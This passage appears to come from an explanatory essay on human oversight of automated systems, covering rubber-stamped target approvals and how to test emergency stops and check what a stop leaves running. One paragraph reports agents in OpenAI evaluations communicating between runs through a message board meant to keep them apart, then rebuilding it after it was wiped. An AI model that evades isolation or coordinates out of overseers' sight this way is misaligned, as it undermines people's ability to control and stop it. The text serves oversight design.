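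Hill and Gerras treat rubber-stamping as a reason to take people out of the decision, but it is at least as good a reason to give each officer fewer targets to review. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes mandatory checkpoints when a situation escalates past defined thresholds, with more human involvement where the risk is higher. These checkpoints still depend on somebody recognising the escalation in time.

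A five-second minimum would rule out the least defensible approvals with little delay, but an organisation could comply just by making its operators wait. Before relying on any minimum, a military should plant false targets in exercises and measure how many its operators reject after 5, 20 and 60 seconds. If they reject no more after 60 seconds than after 5, they need better information or fewer targets rather than more time.

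### Testing a stop

Organisations often have a stop procedure that nobody has tried. *Who Can Say No?* argues that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". It asks organisations to name the person who holds the authority, and to exercise the stop or test it in front of independent observers. It also asks them to say so if they have neither exercised nor tested it.

The test should start with the people who are allowed to use the stop. An inspector can visit the night shift and ask the most junior person to show how they would stop the machine. If that person has to look for a password or ring a manager, their written authority to stop it is of little use. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord that halts the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. The same arrangement suits the warehouse arm, where a needless stop only loses some output. A ventilator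 needs more protection against careless or malicious stops, because stopping it could kill the patient.

Testers should time the whole process, from the decision to stop until the system reaches its safe state, and plan for the slowest result. If 40 agents together take nine actions a second, as estimated earlier, they will take about 270 more actions during a stop that lasts 30 seconds. As with automatic monitors, a short run of successful tests is weak evidence about rare failures, so a stop that protects lives needs hundreds of tests.

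The next step is to find out what a pause or stop has left running. The CME's pause left the fund's selling program running, and Knight Capital's staff made their router's problems worse while trying to fix it live. Closing an AI agent's window may leave behind scheduled tasks, other agents it started, payments queued at a bank, and passwords that still work. Testers can monitor the accounts and network traffic for a day after the stop to see what still changes.

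Stopping a system may also leave the cause of the problem in place. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations used a message board to communicate between runs that the company meant to keep separate. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that OpenAI wiped the board and rebuilt the service behind it, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. So the test has to include the restart, and someone has to check whether the original problem returns.

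The organisation should record the date of each test and repeat it whenever the software, the staff or the layout changes. The number of stops is a poor measure of safety, because frequent stops can mean that people are alert or that the system keeps going wrong. For the warehouse arm, a useful record might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who may use the stop? | Anyone in the area, without asking |
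| How long does it take? | 0.6 seconds to stop and 2 seconds to release its grip, the slowest of 300 tests |
| What does it leave running? | The conveyor, which keeps bringing crates |
| When did someone last exercise it? | 3 November, on the night shift, before the latest software update |

Before the next shift, the manager who reads this record needs to make sure the conveyor stops when the arm does, and have someone repeat the tests with the new software.
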